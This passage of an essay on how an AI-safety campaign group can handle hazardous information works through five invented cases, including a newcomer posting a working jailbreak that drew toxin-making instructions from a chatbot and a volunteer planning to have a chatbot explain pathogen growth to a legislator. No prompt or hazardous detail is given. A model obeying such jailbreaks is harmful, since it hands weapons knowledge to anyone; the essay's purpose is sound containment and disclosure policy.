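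Bots can copy messages too. Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent* explains that a bot with one particular permission can read the text and attachments of messages that aren't addressed to it. Developers can turn on this permission themselves until their bot reaches 10,000 users. Some moderation bots copy a message because it was deleted. The logging bot TrueAudit, for example, records a message's content only if somebody deletes it, according to its *Data & Logging Policy*. A group should therefore find out what its bots store before it urgently needs to remove a message.

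Deleting a post can also destroy the evidence against someone malicious. In *Very Confused on how to handle reports to discord*, a server owner quotes Discord staff as saying that they couldn't verify a deleted message and didn't accept screenshots or bot logs. Another moderator makes a similar complaint in *Reporting deleted messages/banned users*. These are only two users' accounts. A reply to the first sensibly suggests blocking access to the channel until Discord has reviewed the message, which Discord aims to do within 24 to 48 hours for the most serious reports. Moderators could do this when the poster seems to want to hurt people. When the poster was merely careless, which will probably be much more common, they could delete the post at once.

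### Case 1: a newcomer posts a working jailbreak

All five cases are invented. In each, the narrow rule bans working jailbreaks, attack code for unfixed flaws and instructions for making weapons. The gatekeeper has a deputy. The two reviewers come from a rota of four, and both must agree before the group releases a detail.

Someone who joined the server yesterday pastes a prompt into an open channel, along with a chatbot's answer about making a toxin, and asks whether anyone has seen this before. Under the narrow rule, the first moderator to notice can remove the post within minutes, without judging whether the answer is accurate. If the group has a gatekeeper but no list, the moderator has to ask the gatekeeper, and the post may stay up all night if the gatekeeper is asleep. Getting a decision from two reviewers could take even longer. The gatekeeper and two-reviewer policies therefore need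 to let any moderator hide a post before asking for a decision.

A moderator then thanks the newcomer privately, explains the rule and asks them to report the jailbreak to the developer. The newcomer already has the prompt, so nobody else needs to keep it. The moderator should add a second moderator to the conversation, because Discord allows users as young as 13 and PauseAI forbids adults from messaging a minor one-to-one without a parent or guardian's knowledge. The moderators say nothing in the open channel unless somebody asks, and then they name the rule.

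When moderators delete a post, members may suspect they would have left it up if a well-known organiser had written it. Discord's *Developing Server Rules* warns that when moderators decide case by case, they may punish people differently and are hard to hold to account. A short list helps, but deletion makes it hard to check later whether moderators applied it fairly. According to Discord's *Audit Log*, the platform keeps its record of moderators' actions for only 45 days. When a moderator deletes several messages in quick succession, the record may keep only the first reason.

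The author can appeal because they have their own copy of the post. They could have, say, a week to show it privately to someone who had no part in removing it. The group could publish how many appeals succeeded and how many of the removed posts came from organisers.

### Who would do the work?

Volunteer moderators already burn out. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023) attributes this to conflict between moderators, lack of time and daily exposure to toxic behaviour. *The Moderator Experience*, a post about moderators on independent social networks, reports that one in five said they had burned out and that many had no formal guidance. Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, lists overly subjective or reactive decisions among the signs of burnout, so burned-out moderators may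 also treat members less fairly.

Suppose ten doubtful findings arrive each month, and two reviewers spend 45 minutes each on every finding. That makes 15 hours of work a month, or just under four hours for each person on a rota of four. PauseAI asks its onboarding volunteers for two to five hours a week, so the load seems bearable. But if a new model's launch brought 40 findings in a month, each reviewer would need 15 hours, and some would probably give up.

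Anthropic has far more money but faces the same bottleneck. Its models had found 37,966 possible software flaws by 2 November 2026, according to its public dashboard, but the outside firms it hired had reviewed only 6,376. A narrow rule can reduce the load on reviewers because moderators settle the clear cases and pass on only the doubtful ones.

Reviewers also need to be able to refuse a case. The Victorian Government's *Support for staff* recommends letting moderators opt out of topics they expect to find disturbing. British reviewers would have another good reason to opt out, because they could be prosecuted for opening weapons instructions.

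### Case 2: a volunteer wants to show a legislator

A volunteer is meeting a legislator in ten days and wants a chatbot to explain during the meeting how to grow a dangerous pathogen. In the first hour, the group needs only a short description of the plan, without the prompt.

If the narrow rule bans only posting, it would allow the volunteer to show the legislator the answer on a laptop, so it should also ban producing dangerous output on the group's behalf. Even if the legislator could do nothing with the answer, the volunteer would probably generate it several times while rehearsing, and an aide might film the screen.

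A gatekeeper could turn the plan down the same day and suggest a harmless request that the model normally refuses. Two reviewers would probably reach the same decision more slowly, but the delay would do no harm with ten days to spare. The second reviewer might also notice if the volunteer claims more in the script than the demonstration proves.

A commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* writes that their PauseAI chapter lets newcomers bring an experienced volunteer to their first meeting with a politician. The experienced volunteer could ask beforehand what the newcomer plans to present, but may know a lot about lobbying and little about pathogens. If the politician asks to see the dangerous material itself, the volunteer can offer to arrange a briefing with an expert.

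### Case 3: an employee sends unpublished results

An employee of an AI company sends a local organiser a document showing that an unreleased model did surprisingly well at a dangerous task. The organiser shouldn't forward it, upload it to a shared folder or paste it into a chatbot for a summary. They should reply only to confirm receipt and suggest that the employee speak to a lawyer before sending anything else. PauseAI's script for replying to people who report abuse would work here almost unchanged. It thanks the person, promises "I'll keep this as private as I can", and warns that other people may need to know.

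The narrow rule is little help, because results like these may contain no prompt, code or instructions. The organiser, who may be excited and in a hurry, would have to decide alone. With a gatekeeper, only two people need to know who the employee is. But the gatekeeper alone would control a document that could make headlines and might be fake.

Two reviewers could divide the work. The first would deal with the employee and remove anything that might identify them. The second would read only what was left, and could then consider whether the document is genuine and whether the public needs more than the claim.

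The document might never reach the central reviewers, because PauseAI's chapters are largely autonomous and some local groups talk outside its main server. PauseAI could make the policy a condition of using its name and resources, but every local organiser would still need to know whom to contact.

### Case 4: the newsletter wants to link to a paper

On the afternoon the newsletter is due out, its editor wants to link to a published paper on how a virus spreads. The paper includes laboratory methods. The group has to be more careful than it would be on Discord, because it can't delete an email from thousands of inboxes.

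The narrow rule doesn't make clear whether a link counts as instructions. If links always count, the group can't cite much of the science behind its own argument, but if they never do, anyone can get round the rule by posting one. A gatekeeper, if available, could settle the question before the deadline. Two reviewers might need to consult a biologist and miss the deadline.

Under any of the policies, the editor can send the newsletter on time with a link to a news report or official summary, and include the paper the following month if the group clears it. Holding the paper back is overcautious if it is famous but makes more sense if it is obscure.

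Decisions like this can widen a narrow rule without anyone noticing. The editor might leave out a link one year, a moderator might delete a paper's title the next, and eventually members might stop discussing pathogens altogether. PauseAI reviews its safeguarding protocol every year and after any significant incident. Reviewing a rule on hazardous detail after incidents would probably make it longer, because people who have just had a fright are more likely to add a ban than remove one.

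A group could let every item on the list expire after a year unless members renew it in an open meeting. Members can debate whether to ban "working jailbreaks" without seeing one. The group could also decide each doubtful case on its own, so that leaving out one link doesn't ban the next.

### Case 5: a member describes a new threat in an open meeting

At a meeting open to anyone, a member starts to describe a method, unfamiliar to everyone else there, of using AI to cause a disaster. Nobody can consult a gatekeeper or two reviewers within ten seconds, so the chair has to decide alone. The narrow rule doesn't help much either, because the member is offering an idea rather than a recipe.

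The chair should let people talk about what could go wrong, and step in only when a speaker turns to how to cause it or which target is weakest. Saying "Can we pick that up after the meeting?" is enough. Announcing that the idea is too dangerous to discuss would make everyone remember it. Within the hour, the chair should check for recordings, automatic transcripts and any mention of the idea in the chat or shared notes.

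Under the narrow rule, the chair alone decides what goes into the minutes. A gatekeeper could call the member that evening. Two reviewers could also call the member, and could ask an expert, without writing the idea down, whether it is new. Many such ideas will turn out to be well known or unworkable. When one does, the group should put the discussion back in the minutes and tell the member they are free to talk about it. Otherwise members may learn that mentioning a worry gets them silenced, much as newcomers to biosecurity do.

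### What the group says, keeps and reviews

After the first hour, the remaining steps depend more on the case than on the policy:

| Case | What the group says publicly | What it keeps | When someone reconsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The claim, once the developer has fixed it or failed to reply | The date, the subject and the reason for removal | After an appeal, a reply from the developer or 30 days |
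| Demonstration | That it used a harmless request, and why | The plan and the result | Before the next demonstration |
| Leaked results | Nothing until its lawyer has advised | Nothing, unless the lawyer agrees to hold a copy | After legal advice, then every month |
| Newsletter | Its summary and the safer link | The title of the paper and the reason | Before the next issue |
| Threat idea | That a member raised a possible misuse | One general sentence | Within a week |

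The policies differ in who would reconsider a decision. Under the narrow rule, a moderator who took no part in the first decision would do it. The deputy or the independent outsider would reconsider a gatekeeper's decisions, and the other two people on the rota would reconsider those made by two reviewers.

### A public log of withheld items

Members can't object to a decision they don't know about. The group could record in a public log that it withheld something and why, without giving the detail.

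Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* is a working example from software security. The team has kept this public list of flaws since it began announcing them without their details. On 3 November 2026, it had 44 entries still within their deadline. A separate list of overdue flaws had six entries, and five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which makes the log more believable because those entries embarrass its owner.

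Announcing hidden flaws might also attract attackers. Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the idea in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reports only a prediction that the policy would have no effect on attacks. A campaign group has more reason to worry when an entry concerns a chatbot, so it could leave out the chatbot's name until the developer has fixed the problem.

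Anthropic reveals the details of its software findings in stages. Before it reports a flaw, its public ledger shows only a date and a hash. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status and severity. It adds the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger and are marked as such. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it listed the hash, so outsiders have to trust the company about them.

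A volunteer group could manage with something simpler. These entries are invented:

| Entry | Material | Reason for withholding | Who has seen it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Working jailbreak | The developer hasn't fixed it | People in the channel, one moderator and the developer | Next review in July |
| 8 | Link to a paper | No biologist was available before the deadline | The editor and two reviewers | Released the following month |
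| 9 | Threat idea | It seemed to identify a weak target | People at the meeting and two reviewers | Withdrawn, because the idea was well known |

Entry 9 records a mistake, and the group should keep the entry. If a quarter of the entries turn out to be mistakes like this one, the reviewers are probably too cautious. If the number of entries doubles in a year, members can ask whether the group is receiving more dangerous material or applying the rule more widely.

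Reasons for withholding details need to be specific enough for people to check later, unlike "too dangerous to discuss". For example, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it explained that it couldn't give details of most of the flaws it had found because more than 99% had no patch yet.

The group should publish the log every three months, not after each decision. Immediate entries might lead people to look for copies of a post that moderators had just deleted. They could also expose the employee in the third case, if the company compared the date of an entry with its records of who had opened the document. The group might have to leave such a case out until the employee is safe, and it should say openly that it sometimes does this.

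Readers can't tell whether other entries are missing too. The independent outsider could compare the log with the reviewers' private records twice a year and publish whether they match. That would catch entries missing from the log, but not decisions that nobody recorded. A moderator could report those through PauseAI's existing anonymous feedback form.
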